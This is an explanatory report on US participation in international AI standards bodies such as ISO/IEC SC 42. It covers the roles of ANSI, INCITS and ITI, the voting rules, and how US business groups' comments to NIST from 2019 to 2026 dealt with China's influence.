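# ANSI and US industry on international AI standards and China's role in them

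## How the United States takes part in international AI standards

Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are written agreements on matters such as what terms mean, how to test systems and how companies should manage the risks of the AI they build or buy. In the United States, companies have led this work, with federal agencies taking part as one participant among many. China's growing role in the international committees has led to a dispute over whether the US government should keep this arrangement or treat AI standards as a contest with China and steer the national effort.

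The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private non-profit that coordinates US standards work, wants the government to remain a participant in that work. So do the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, and the US Chamber of Commerce, a general business lobby. They believe that AI standards should be voluntary, that industry should write most of them, and that the bodies that agree on them should stay open to experts from every country, including China. ANSI and ITI also help run this system, so it is useful to understand how it works before considering their arguments.

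### What a standard is, and when it binds

*A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) uses the usual international definition of a standard, which is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The plan was published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that coordinates federal standards policy. Americans usually speak of a voluntary consensus standard, a technical document that interested parties agree on under open rules and that nobody has to follow unless a law or contract requires it. A standards body is any organisation that develops such documents, whether a formal international body, a professional society or an industry consortium.

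ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an example of how a voluntary standard can become binding. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews by which the organisation governs its use of AI. It does not set criteria that particular models must meet. A company may adopt it only to improve its own governance. But a bank buying credit-scoring software can require a certificate of conformity in the contract, which binds a supplier that signs. A government agency can set the same condition in a tender, which excludes bidders without a certificate. A legislature can require conformity by law, or accept it as evidence that a company took reasonable care.

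The committee behind ISO/IEC 42001 has since published ISO/IEC 42006, which sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. But NIST expects that regulations will require only some AI standards, and that most will work only if organisations find them useful enough to adopt.

The usual account of standards and national power comes from telecoms, and it fits AI poorly. A phone has to use the same protocol as the network, so a company whose patented technology ends up in the standard can collect licence fees from other companies. AI systems often work without shared interfaces. NIST describes AI standards so far as serving a "trailing edge" function, settling terms, governance practices and ways of measuring for technology already in use. Of the 28 documents that the main international AI committee had published by June 2024, NIST counted three that focused on measurement.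 On that record, a country that dominated the committee would gain influence over vocabulary and over what auditors look for, but there is little sign that it would earn royalties. NIST leaves open the possibility of standard data formats and model interfaces later, which would bring AI closer to the telecoms case.

### From a company's expert to the international committee

The committee is SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of ISO and IEC are national standards bodies or committees, one per country. SC 42 belongs to their joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, and first met in Beijing in April 2018. By September 2025, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), SC 42 had 49 participating members, 26 observers and more than 800 experts.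 It had published 40 documents and was working on 61 projects.

The committee works slowly compared with the pace of AI development. According to the meeting records in ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), members set up an advisory group on an AI management standard in October 2019, approved the justification study in April 2020 and approved a project plan in October 2020. The standard came out three years later, and OpenAI released ChatGPT while the committee was still working on the text.

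Suppose an engineer at Microsoft thinks that an SC 42 draft defines a term badly. She can't vote on the draft because only national members vote, so she takes her objection to the US technical advisory group for SC 42, the committee of US companies, agencies and others that settles the American position. The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) runs that group. If the other members agree with her, her objection becomes part of the US comments on the draft. INCITS sends the US position to ANSI, which submits it as the US member of ISO.

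Under ANSI's *International Procedures* (2025), the advisory group also proposes new standards, nominates American experts to the working groups that draft them, and picks the US delegation for committee meetings. The group therefore supplies the technical substance of the US position, while ANSI accredits and supervises the group and hears final appeals.

An organisation earns a vote in an INCITS committee by attending meetings, signing a membership agreement and paying a fee. Each organisation gets one vote, however many experts it sends, except the Defense Department, which may have up to four (INCITS, 2021). Only what ANSI calls US National Interested Parties may vote on a US position. These are organisations based in the United States, government bodies, citizens, permanent residents and the US branches of foreign companies.

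In April 2024, most members of INCITS's Artificial Intelligence committee were companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Apple, Intel and Amazon Web Services, along with users of AI such as John Deere and Kaiser Permanente. NIST, the State Department, the National Security Agency and the Food and Drug Administration were also members, as were two universities and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. Futurewei Technologies, the US research subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei, was a member on the same footing as the American subsidiaries of Nokia and Hitachi. A Chinese-owned company therefore had a say in the US position on international AI standards, but it was one of several dozen members, and the officers the committee listed for 2024 came from CertientAI, Google, Accenture and Microsoft.

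### INCITS, ITI and the secretariat

ITI has long had close ties to INCITS. According to INCITS's *Overview*, a business-equipment manufacturers' association that later became ITI sponsored the committee when it began in 1960. INCITS now describes itself as "affiliated with" ITI, but the relationship is closer than that phrase suggests. Under the 2021 rules, ITI sponsors INCITS and serves as its secretariat, and ITI's president decides whether to waive an organisation's membership fee. In ANSI's *U.S. Participation in ISO Activities* (2025), the contact for the SC 42 advisory group has an ITI email address. In June 2026 NIST, a federal agency, gave notice that it intended to buy its INCITS membership for the following year from ITI without seeking other bids.

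ITI lobbies Washington to leave standards to industry, and it also provides the staff for the committee in which industry writes the US position. This role does not give ITI control, because the secretariat has no vote on the INCITS Executive Board, which has the final say over the technical committees' work. INCITS must also follow ANSI's balance requirement, under which no single category of interest should normally hold a majority on the board, or more than a third where the standard concerns safety. But the rules divide technology producers into three categories, for hardware, for software and for both, and put distributors and service providers in separate categories. Suppliers could therefore outnumber users, academics and government combined without any one category exceeding its limit. INCITS tests for dominance only when an affected party complains in writing.

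ANSI is also the secretariat of SC 42. ISO still listed it in that role in June 2026, with an American, Wael William Diab, as chair until the end of 2027. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC JTC 1 Information Technology*, ANSI is secretariat of the parent committee too. A secretariat handles administration and procedure and is supposed to be neutral, though under ISO's rules it nominates the chair. The role also depends on private money, because ANSI takes on a secretariat only if the interested parties commit to covering its costs for at least three years. Other countries hold many of the remaining posts. In November 2024, the heads of SC 42's five main working groups came from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China.

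### Other places where standards are made

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a United Nations agency whose members are governments. Unlike ISO and IEC, it is based on a treaty, and the State Department, not ANSI, leads US participation. Companies can take part in ITU work, but diplomats present the national position. This arrangement suits countries whose governments direct their standards policy, and it is a major reason American businesses prefer that AI standards be made elsewhere.

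In professional societies and consortia, companies or individual experts take part directly rather than through a national delegation. Examples include the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) and MLCommons, a consortium best known for AI benchmarks. The IEEE, MLCommons and the ITU are all official liaisons of SC 42 and can read its documents.

The United States lets companies lead on standards, which is unusual among large economies. NIST contrasts this approach with those of the European Union and China, where government plays a larger part, and concedes that governments in such systems have more leverage to use standards for competition and geopolitical influence. That concession could support an argument for the federal government to take charge, but NIST did not draw that conclusion. It kept to a plan in which the federal government is one of many stakeholders.

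### The legal basis

The United States favors private standards by law as well as by custom. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards instead of their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The act also directs agencies to take part in standards bodies when this serves the public interest and fits their missions and budgets. Circular A-119, from the White House budget office, sets rules for carrying out these duties. It describes a voluntary consensus body as one with openness, a balance of interests, due process, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus.

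Neither document forbids the federal government from doing more. Memo M-12-08, which the budget office and two other White House offices issued in January 2012, keeps private leadership as the norm but allows the government to convene the parties or take a more active role where a national priority is at stake. Both sides of the present dispute can therefore cite the memo in their favor.

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have agreed to base their technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist. In 2000, a WTO committee adopted principles for deciding which standards count as international: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The principles concern how a standards body works and do not include a list of approved bodies.

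### The 2023 strategy

On 4 May 2023 the Biden White House released its *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology*, which covers eight fields of technology, including AI. The White House wrote that strategic competitors such as China "seek to undermine the integrity of longstanding standards development processes". It accused China of using investment and economic pressure to win votes for its proposals, of steering work towards organisations where it has most influence, and of promoting standards through proxy companies without regard to technical merit.

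The White House gave no example, from AI or any other field, to support these serious charges. It wrote that China "is seen as using" economic pressure, without identifying who holds that view. Its response was also milder than the charges. It resolved to "reaffirm and strengthen" the private-sector-led approach, and warned that autocratic governments would like the United States to abandon it. ANSI welcomed the document the next day in *U.S. Government Releases National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023).

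The strategy has four goals:

- **Investment.** More federal research money, on the theory that good technical contributions come from good research, and support for standards on security and resilience. The White House cited a budget request of $210 billion, but that was for all federal research and development, so the figure reveals little about money for standards.
- **Participation.** Fewer obstacles for companies, better communication between them and the government, and more American and allied officers in standards bodies. The White House acknowledged that some companies stay away for reasons of their own: the technology is immature, they fear for their intellectual property, or they have nearer priorities.
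- **Workforce.** Training for people who can do the work, in companies, universities and agencies. US-held leadership positions in ISO had fallen by 10 percent between 2016 and 2021.
- **Integrity and inclusivity.** Closer coordination with allies to defend fair process, and help for poorer countries to take part. The passage on China belongs to this goal.

One obstacle to US participation was the government's own export controls. They had left companies unsure what they could lawfully share in a committee with a firm on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports of goods and technology need a licence. The White House said a 2022 revision of the rules, which authorised the release of certain technology and software for standards work, had already lowered this barrier.

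To turn the government's 2023 strategy into a programme, NIST published its *Request for Information on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards* (2023) on 7 September, with 22 questions for the public and a deadline of 6 November. The request described the government's strategy as a complement to ANSI's United States Standards Strategy, which ANSI revises every five years. NIST's roadmap for carrying out the government's strategy followed in 2024. ANSI's board approved the latest edition of its strategy in December 2025, and ANSI's *United States Standards Strategy* gives January 2026 as the launch date.

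The federal government has had separate plans for AI standards. NIST published the first, on federal engagement, in August 2019. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 called for a new plan with a global scope. NIST asked for comments that December, issued a draft in April 2024 and published the final plan in July. It received more than 65 comments on AI standards in the first round and another 57 on the draft. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but NIST published a new version of the plan that April with only minor editorial changes, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025).

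## What ANSI and the business groups asked the government to do

Most of what American business has written about AI standards and China is in letters to NIST, which asks for public comments when it drafts a plan. The letters come from ANSI, the trade associations and some large companies. They are good evidence of what an organisation was willing to ask for in public at the time. They are weaker evidence of what its members think, because an association needs wording that most of them can accept. They do not prove that an organisation's claims about China, or about how well standards bodies work, are true.

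ANSI's members include companies, trade associations, professional societies, consumer organisations and government agencies. For its December 2023 reply to NIST, ANSI (2023) combined comments from stakeholders with themes from a listening session it had hosted on 16 November. It submitted the reply on behalf of the "private-sector standardization community", despite its government members.

### ITI and the "AI standards race"

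While NIST was preparing the first federal plan for AI standards, ITI (2019) wrote in June that governments should resist "notions of 'winning the AI standards race'" and should not use standards to advance only their own industries. It argued that a country gains nothing by proposing a standard first, since committees adopt the suitable proposals and reject the rest. It judged success by how much new work US companies had started and how much of their text remained in final drafts. These measures still compare countries, but they are better than counting proposals or attendees.

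ITI mentioned China once in that letter. It noted governments' worries about Chinese work on AI standards, and replied that this work followed a top-down model that prescribes technical capabilities and may limit innovation by competitors. ITI's July *Response to Draft "Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards"* (2019) did not mention China. In it, ITI wrote that nobody should treat standardization as "a venue for achieving national advantage".

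ITI also cautioned the government against designating the bodies in which AI standards should be developed, arguing that industry was better placed to choose. The same June letter advised NIST to concentrate on established international bodies such as JTC 1, and pointed to SC 42 as the main committee for basic AI standards. These requests are compatible, because NIST could send its experts to those bodies without the government naming them as official venues. But ITI was steering NIST towards a process that ITI helps to run. Microsoft, by contrast, objected in its *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement* (2019) that NIST's draft seemed to equate standards with ISO and IEC standards, and asked for a statement that many types of industry organisation produce them too.

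These requests still left a role for the government. ITI wanted federal experts to attend committees consistently, and proposed a Federal AI Standards Coordination Board, under the Commerce Department, to align agencies' needs. It asked agencies to avoid writing a single named standard into regulations or tenders, because doing so could shut out suppliers that supported a different one. It also wanted federal officials to exchange information on AI standards and ethics with counterparts in "like-minded countries", so that companies would not face conflicting national positions on ethics. That request was modest, but business groups later disagreed about how far such cooperation should go.

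### Whether to organise with allies

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments to NIST on the PRC's Policies and Influence*, went much further in January 2022. NIST was then looking into the influence of the People's Republic of China (PRC) on standards for emerging technologies, which partly explains why the Chamber named China throughout while ITI had barely mentioned it. The Chamber recommended six priorities:

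1. Support standards bodies that have fair and anonymous voting, protect intellectual property and disclose who takes part.
2. Hold regular talks with companies about state interference in those bodies.
3. Give US companies incentives to take part.
4. Bring companies' views into diplomacy, and set up a coordination mechanism with a small group of allies.
5. Preserve the approach to internet policy in which companies, experts and civil society take part alongside governments.
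6. Exempt standards work from the export controls attached to the Entity List.

Most of these requests were compatible with what ITI had asked for, but the coordination mechanism was different. The Chamber wanted the United States to work with countries such as Canada, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Australia to counter governments that tried to dominate international bodies. The partners would also encourage the adoption of standards they had developed themselves. This fits awkwardly with the Chamber's complaint about "country-specific standards" in the same document. The Chamber could answer that companies would write the allied standards, whereas the Chinese state directs China's. A Chinese company asked to adopt the allied standards might not be persuaded.

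The Chamber also proposed that the United States consider trade sanctions coordinated with allies, or action at the WTO, if China's conduct in standards bodies amounted to "exclusionary practices", a term the Chamber did not define.

The Chamber was cautious about the evidence of Chinese influence, warning that the number of Chinese proposals was not always a sign of success. It said companies sitting in the committees knew more about the quality of Chinese contributions. In an appendix, it listed ways to influence a standard, from voting to shaping a project at the start. It judged several indirect methods, such as privately asking other members for support, hard to measure. It ranked chairing a committee or serving as lead editor as the strongest indirect method, but added that people in these posts generally cannot directly influence a standard's content.

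The US-China Business Council, which represents 280 American companies that do business with China, took nearly the opposite view of standards groups formed with allies in its *Comments on Implementation of the United States Government National Standards Strategy* (2023). It told NIST on 19 December 2023 that an "exclusionary posture toward China" would encourage parallel standards systems, and that US companies would bear most of the cost. It saw the same danger in groups formed with allies, because China might respond with competing standards that American companies could neither follow closely nor help write.

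The council wanted NIST to examine standards bodies one by one and identify specific cases in which China had used improper influence. It also proposed talks with China and asked the government to fill the post of standards attaché at the US embassy in Beijing. Its members have a commercial interest in good relations with China, but the council also raised concerns about Chinese policy. It wrote that China's financial incentives for setting international standards, and standards work in China-led multilateral arrangements, help China export a state-led system.

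The council suggested using groupings such as the Quadrilateral Security Dialogue, whose members are the United States, Japan, India and Australia, to train people in other countries in the open, industry-led approach. It objected only to allied groups that would write standards, so its disagreement with the Chamber was narrower than it first looks. Both organisations doubted that counting Chinese proposals revealed much. Both also asked the government to find out exactly where distortions were occurring, though neither identified any in AI standards.

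The Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA) took a position closer to the council's. In the headings of its comments, dated two days later, TIA (2023) calls for "global standards, not balkanization" and a narrow definition of the government's role in security. Although it opposed government direction, TIA also used the headings to call for targeted federal grants to support standards development.

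TechNet, a network of technology executives, used different language for different audiences. In its letter to NIST of 30 May 2024 (TechNet, 2024), it supported dialogue with "allied and competing nations". In its press statement about the letter, it warned that "hostile nations" wanted to set international AI standards and that America had to lead instead of having rules dictated to it. TechNet did not propose excluding anyone or imposing sanctions in either text, and in both it asked for standards based on science and for a partnership between government and industry. The press statement alone makes TechNet seem much closer to the Chamber's 2022 position than the letter does.

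### ANSI's objections to the 2023 strategy and the roadmap

ANSI had welcomed the White House's 2023 strategy in May, but in its December comments it complained that the strategy treated standards "largely through a national security lens". The White House had already reaffirmed private-sector leadership, so the complaint was more about the purpose of standards work than about who should lead it. But the purpose affects who gets to choose the priorities and partners. The government has a strong claim to choose them if the main reason for taking part is national security, while companies have the stronger claim if the main reasons are trade and products that work together.

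NIST's draft roadmap exposed this disagreement. In July, ANSI (2024) submitted another coordinated response that listed "red flags" in the draft. The two most important were "shared leadership" and coordination with like-minded states. Shared leadership could make the government a joint leader of standards work rather than a participant in it. ANSI was also now objecting to coordination with like-minded states, although the Chamber had wanted more of it in 2022 and ITI had wanted a mild version in 2019. Industry therefore had no single position on allies for NIST to accept or reject.

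Other groups were less alarmed by the draft. On 12 July, the day ANSI announced its response, the Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) also wrote to NIST. SIIA (2024) commended NIST for taking account of stakeholders' views and for "developing a comprehensive plan". ANSI's stronger reaction makes sense because it coordinates the standards system whose leadership the government was proposing to share, whereas SIIA represents companies in the information business.

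ANSI and NIST worked together despite this disagreement. In the same month, ANSI hosted a session on the challenges of AI and machine learning under a cooperative agreement with NIST. The session was part of a project on how public-private partnerships could support standards development. ANSI wanted government help with standards and was receiving some, but it resisted the idea that this help should give the government a share of the leadership.

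The government released the final roadmap on 26 July, two weeks after ANSI's response. The White House's *Implementing the National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2024), a fact sheet on the roadmap, describes standards development as "led by the private sector and enhanced by partnerships with public institutions". That wording is much closer to what ANSI wanted than "shared leadership" is. But the White House kept coordination with like-minded allies, against ANSI's wishes.

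It is hard to tell how much ANSI influenced this. The White House had promised private-sector leadership in 2023, before any of these comments, so the fact sheet may simply repeat existing policy. ANSI praised the result. In *US Government Releases Implementation Roadmap for NSSCET* (2024), Mary Saunders, ANSI's senior vice president for government relations, supported better coordination among federal agencies and sustained funding for research. She also welcomed government experts' direct engagement "as stakeholders", wording that puts them back among the other participants. NIST's own announcement included a statement from Saunders describing the US system as "open, market-driven, and private sector-led".

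### Requests about AI in particular

The main consultations solely about AI in this period were on the AI engagement plan, and the requests were mostly practical. In February, before there was a draft, ITI (2024) asked NIST to put more people and money into JTC 1, in proportion to the AI work the president had assigned to NIST. ITI also wanted NIST to contribute its own documents to ISO and IEC. NIST had been publishing separate guides on how its framework for managing AI risks related to international standards, and ITI hoped closer alignment would make them less necessary.

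Without naming China, ITI also wanted the United States to persuade other countries to prefer international standards to their own. It asked the government to make visas easier for foreign standards experts to get, because delays were keeping some of them away from meetings in the United States. The Business Council had made the same point two months earlier, adding that organisers often moved meetings abroad, including to China, and that people from the host country usually attend in greater numbers. If so, slow visas may weaken the influence the US government is trying to protect.

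ANSI (2024) sent its comments on the draft plan on 31 May, a day after TechNet. Companies usually can't attend when governments discuss standards among themselves, and this was TechNet's main concern. It wanted agencies to consult industry so that American companies could support whatever the governments agreed. ITI had similarly asked for industry to join the discussions on AI standards in the commercial and technology dialogues that the Commerce and State Departments hold with other countries. It wanted the results of those discussions to go to the international standards bodies.

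TechNet also objected to the discussion of social considerations in NIST's draft, which it worried would distract from consistent and unbiased ways of evaluating AI systems. It preferred international agreements based on common scientific practice, with particular cultural risks left to individual nations.

In the final plan, NIST kept the government as one stakeholder among many, as the business groups wanted. This is poor evidence that their comments changed anything, because NIST and industry agreed on the central question before the consultation began. TechNet had already praised the April draft for acknowledging the success of industry-led standards.

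If Microsoft is typical, companies writing in their own names have said less about China than their associations have. Neither its 2019 comments nor the standards section of its February 2024 letter mentions the country. In that section, Microsoft (2024) asked NIST to follow ANSI's strategy and to avoid "picking (or being perceived to pick) standards 'winners and losers'". Microsoft came closest to the subject in 2019, when it warned that other nations, which it did not name, could combine open-source software with regulation to create trade barriers against American companies. It gave this as a reason for the United States to keep to the WTO principles itself.

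Microsoft, OpenAI, Lockheed Martin, Mastercard and Hitachi were among the companies that commented individually on the draft AI engagement plan (NIST, 2024). Microsoft's comment did not discuss China's role, and the company gave no reason for leaving it out. A company with customers, suppliers or engineers in China may prefer to let an association raise the subject.

### How ANSI's language changed

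After President Trump returned to office, his administration asked for ideas for an AI Action Plan. In its reply of 14 March, ANSI (2025) again described the government as "one of many stakeholders" in standards development. It asked agencies to support their experts steadily throughout a standards project, and to concentrate on standards useful across many industries, such as those on terminology, safety and bias. It attached a list of 27 accredited standards developers with AI work in particular sectors, from dentistry to cable television. ANSI told the administration that cooperation on standards was critical to "our national interests and U.S. global leadership", but it did not mention China or repeat its complaint about the national security lens.

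ANSI was also revising its own strategy, in which geopolitics became prominent. In the public draft of August 2025, ANSI wrote that "rising geopolitical tensions" and shifting trade patterns were creating market uncertainty. In a briefing for government officials that September, ANSI (2025) warned that geopolitical forces "could fragment international standards" and harm American companies' access to markets. The executive summary of ANSI's final *United States Standards Strategy, 2025* (2025) sets the objective of strengthening the US commitment to international standards by "defending against geopolitical manipulation".

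The last phrase is a stronger claim than the other two. Tension and fragmentation can come from any side, including American export controls, but manipulation requires someone to do it, and this is close to what the White House accused China of in 2023. ANSI did not say in the objective whom it had in mind. A member of the strategy's review committees was more explicit when inviting comments on the draft. The blog post *United States Standards Strategy Update Available for Comment* introduces the revision with a newspaper opinion piece headed "If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China will".

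ANSI's view of the threat also moved closer to the government's, and towards the way of thinking ANSI had criticised in December 2023. It now presents leadership in standards as a source of economic strength, "national security, and quality of life". When it launched the strategy on 6 January, ANSI (2026) spoke of "intensifying geopolitical competition", and NIST repeated the phrase in *United States Standards Strategy Released* (2026). But ANSI did not accept the remedy it had opposed in the draft roadmap. It still wants the private sector to lead and international standards to come from processes that follow the WTO principles.

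Laurie Locascio, who was director of NIST during the consultations of 2023 and 2024, was ANSI's president and chief executive by September 2025. While she was at NIST, Microsoft and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, both addressed comments to her by name, and ANSI complained to the agency about viewing standards through a national security lens. She led ANSI as it finished a strategy that included national security among its aims. Her arrival may have influenced the wording, but people from industry, government, academia and consumer groups also helped write the strategy. Saunders, who had spoken for ANSI on the roadmap in 2024, was still in charge of its government relations.

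## Why industry trusts open rules, and the case against

The business groups based their requests to NIST largely on the belief that the rules of international committees already protect the United States. In its June 2019 letter, ITI wrote that all international standards organisations follow World Trade Organization practices that prevent any one company or country from gaining a strategic advantage. In 2023, the US-China Business Council made the narrower point that each country has one vote in ISO and IEC committees.

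### Whether the rules stop one country taking control

The 21st edition of the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026) sets out the current rules. According to ISO (2026), this edition took effect on 5 October and replaced the separate supplement that JTC 1 and its subcommittees, including SC 42, had used. A project can go through six stages before publication.

| Stage | What happens | What the project needs to move on |
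|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores an idea | A formal proposal within 24 months |
| Proposal | Participating members vote, usually over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of those voting, and experts from at least five members that voted in favour |
| Preparatory | Experts write a working draft | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Members comment on the draft for at least eight weeks | The chair's judgement that members have reached consensus |
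| Enquiry | All national members may vote over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | All national members may vote on the final text over six weeks | The same as at enquiry |

The committee can skip the approval stage if the draft passes at enquiry and needs no technical changes.

Suppose 40 participating members vote and nobody else does. A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes, which means at least 27, so 14 votes against defeat it. A draft is easier to stop because it fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, so 11 votes can block it even if the other 29 members support it. If all 49 of SC 42's participating members voted, a proposal would need 33 votes, and 13 votes against would block a draft.

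In the committee of 40, China could not pass a proposal without the votes of 26 other countries, and the United States could stop a draft with ten others voting against it. This is good evidence for industry's claim. But China could also hold up a draft that American companies wanted if ten other countries joined it.

The power to block has limits. Countries outside the committee can vote on a draft, and ISO and IEC include their votes in the total when working out the quarter. If 20 of them voted in favour, 11 votes against would be 11 out of 60, and the draft would pass. The committee can also turn a failed draft into a Technical Specification, which is meant for subjects still under development and needs approval from only two-thirds of the participating members voting. A draft with 27 votes in favour and 13 against would fail as an international standard but could pass as a Technical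 Specification. Abstentions don't count, so if ten of the 40 members abstained, 20 votes in favour would pass a proposal and eight against would block a draft.

Critics can reply that a one-country, one-vote system rewards lobbying. A country with no AI industry has the same vote as the United States, and may care more about a loan or a trade deal than about the text of an AI standard. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote in a discussion of 5G that China compels countries benefiting from its Belt and Road infrastructure programme to adopt its standards. It also described large Chinese delegations at standards meetings, to which American firms usually send only a few people because of the cost. A larger delegation could help a country during the months of drafting before the vote, though it does not give the country more votes.

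The rules on explaining votes do little to prevent such lobbying. ISO and IEC disregard a vote against a draft unless the member gives technical reasons, which makes purely political opposition harder. But members don't have to give reasons for a vote in favour, so a government can still win support through a loan or a threat.

The Business Council answered that standards bodies are "adept at addressing bloc voting to the limited extent that it occurs". It did not explain how they do this or give an example. The Directives allow appeals, and any two participating members that disagree with the chair's plans for a draft can force a discussion at a meeting. These safeguards help if a chair mishandles a draft, but they don't stop a bloc from winning a properly run vote.

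ITI therefore overstated its case. The rules stop a country from winning alone, but the White House complained in 2023 that China uses investment and economic pressure to win other countries' votes.

### What counts of proposals and chairs reveal

In November 2026, Chinese regulators announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 49 of these are for particular sectors, such as smart cities and intelligent manufacturing. Xinhua did not separate published standards from unfinished projects. Business groups have long argued that such figures are a poor measure of influence.

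The U.S. Chamber of Commerce offered a better guide in its 2022 comments, a table that ranks the ways of influencing a standard roughly from weakest to strongest:

| Direct | Indirect |
|---|---|
| Vote | Ask other members to support the same position |
| Attend and take part in meetings consistently | Ask the committee's leading experts to support the position in meetings |
| Send in written comments that the committee accepts | Be a leading expert whom other members trust |
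| Propose a project that wins approval and reaches publication | Chair the committee or serve as lead editor |
| Contribute early, while the project's scope is still open | |

On this ranking, a rejected proposal gains its sponsor nothing. The Business Council added that most standards change greatly between proposal and publication, and that a standard proposed from China will not necessarily lead anyone to use Chinese technology. It also wrote that larger Chinese delegations had not necessarily led to proportionately more Chinese proposals being adopted. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), another think tank, was similarly cautious about the usual Washington account of a Chinese takeover of standards bodies, writing that "parts of that narrative ring true".

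But the Chamber's table also counts against ITI, which had argued that nobody gains a first-mover advantage by proposing a standard. The Chamber ranked early contributions as the most powerful direct method, with a successful proposal just below. The Directives partly support the Chamber's view, because the proposer nominates the project's leader and must supply at least an outline of the first draft. The leader must set aside any national position, and other countries can rewrite the text, but choosing where the work starts is still an advantage. Counts of successful proposals are therefore somewhat informative.

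The Chamber probably also understated the power of chairs. It thought they generally couldn't influence content directly. But under the Directives, the chair judges whether members have reached consensus, and can decide that an objection is not serious enough to hold up a draft. The chair can also let a project skip the committee stage, and has a say in how to handle the comments that countries attach to their votes. An American currently chairs SC 42.

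The Chamber admitted that three of the four indirect methods of influence are difficult to measure, which is a larger problem for its argument. Only a few people know when one member privately asks another for support, and opinions differ about who counts as a trusted expert. A count, whether low or high, therefore can't show how much influence China has.

The Chamber's remedy is regular talks between the government and companies. These would help, but the companies have their own interests, and the Chamber did not report what any of them had seen in AI committees. ITI prefers to measure whether a country's contributions are accepted into final drafts. That would be easier to check, because committees circulate the comments they receive and have to respond to them, but ITI gave no figures on this for AI.

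Another test is whether anyone uses the standards. In December 2026, the People's Daily Overseas Edition quoted Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a Chinese state standards institute, as saying that EU bodies had adopted a China-led data quality standard as a reference for assessing compliance with AI rules. If he is right, that standard may matter more than dozens of unused ones.

### Who would pay for rival standards

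The Business Council's warning that China would answer exclusion with rival standards, mostly hurting American companies, makes most sense for companies that sell worldwide. For example, a company that sells hiring software in 30 countries can use one ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to show customers in all of them how it governs its AI. If a China-led group of countries required a different standard, the company would need a second audit and perhaps a second set of internal procedures, under rules it had no part in writing. A company that sold only in the United States would be largely unaffected.

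The council wrote that this was already happening in home networking, where American export restrictions had encouraged competing Chinese standards. It did not estimate the cost there or in AI, but the cost in AI is probably lower for now. Home devices have to connect to each other, so incompatible standards can force a company to make separate products. AI standards so far mostly cover terms, governance and measurement, so a split would mainly duplicate paperwork and audits.

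It is also not clear that a split in standards would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones. Sun Wei, a Chinese standards official, told the same newspaper that Chinese AI companies already struggle with certification abroad because laws and standards differ between countries. China therefore has its own reasons to avoid a split, which makes the council's warning about retaliation a little less convincing.

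A single system also has drawbacks. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, pointed out that countries that keep Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks will still have to pay to use those companies' patents. Other drawbacks may not affect companies financially. Lawfare also described a design for smart street lights that ZTE and China Mobile proposed and the ITU adopted as an international standard. Encode, an AI advocacy group, objected that Chinese-backed standards of this kind include video monitoring. A manufacturer loses nothing if the standard includes a camera, and may sell more equipment. Residents who might object are unlikely to be at the meeting where the standard is discussed.

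*China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) extends this concern to AI, citing a Chinese government think tank's safety benchmark that tests how models handle "sensitive politics", including territorial sovereignty. Wong and Fedasiuk argue that the spread of China's regulatory approach would make exporting easier for Chinese developers and create costs and political dilemmas for American ones. If they are right, American companies would bear some of the political consequences and have a commercial reason to want their government involved. But the benchmark is domestic, and would still have to pass the votes described above to become an ISO/IEC standard.

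The clearest case of governments stopping a Chinese proposal is New IP, an internet standards plan that Chinese engineers took to a UN telecoms forum in 2019. Tews and Hogg (2025) write in *If the U.S. Doesn't Set Global Tech Standards, China Will* that it would have attached a user's identity to everything they did online. China shelved it after fierce opposition from Western governments.

New IP and the street lights both came up at the ITU, where governments are the members, so neither shows that industry-led committees fail. The Chamber had warned that China and other authoritarian states were trying to bring AI under the ITU, and wanted Washington to limit the agency's expansion. These cases strengthen the argument for developing AI standards elsewhere, but they also show why companies need their government to oppose such proposals at the ITU.

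ANSI and ITI have a more direct interest in this dispute, since both run secretariats under the present system. They could lose work and standing if the government moved AI standards into new groups of allies or took over setting the American position.

This doesn't make them wrong, and people who run committees usually understand them better than outside critics do. But it is a reason to trust claims anyone can check, such as the voting thresholds, more than general assurances that the system prevents anyone from gaining an advantage.

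### Whether American pressure would encourage others

Business groups also argue that the United States can't persuade other governments to leave standards to industry if it stops doing so itself. The Business Council wanted Washington to keep advocating the open system and so remain a model for China and Europe. One objection is that China and Europe have seen this model for decades and still give their governments a larger role.

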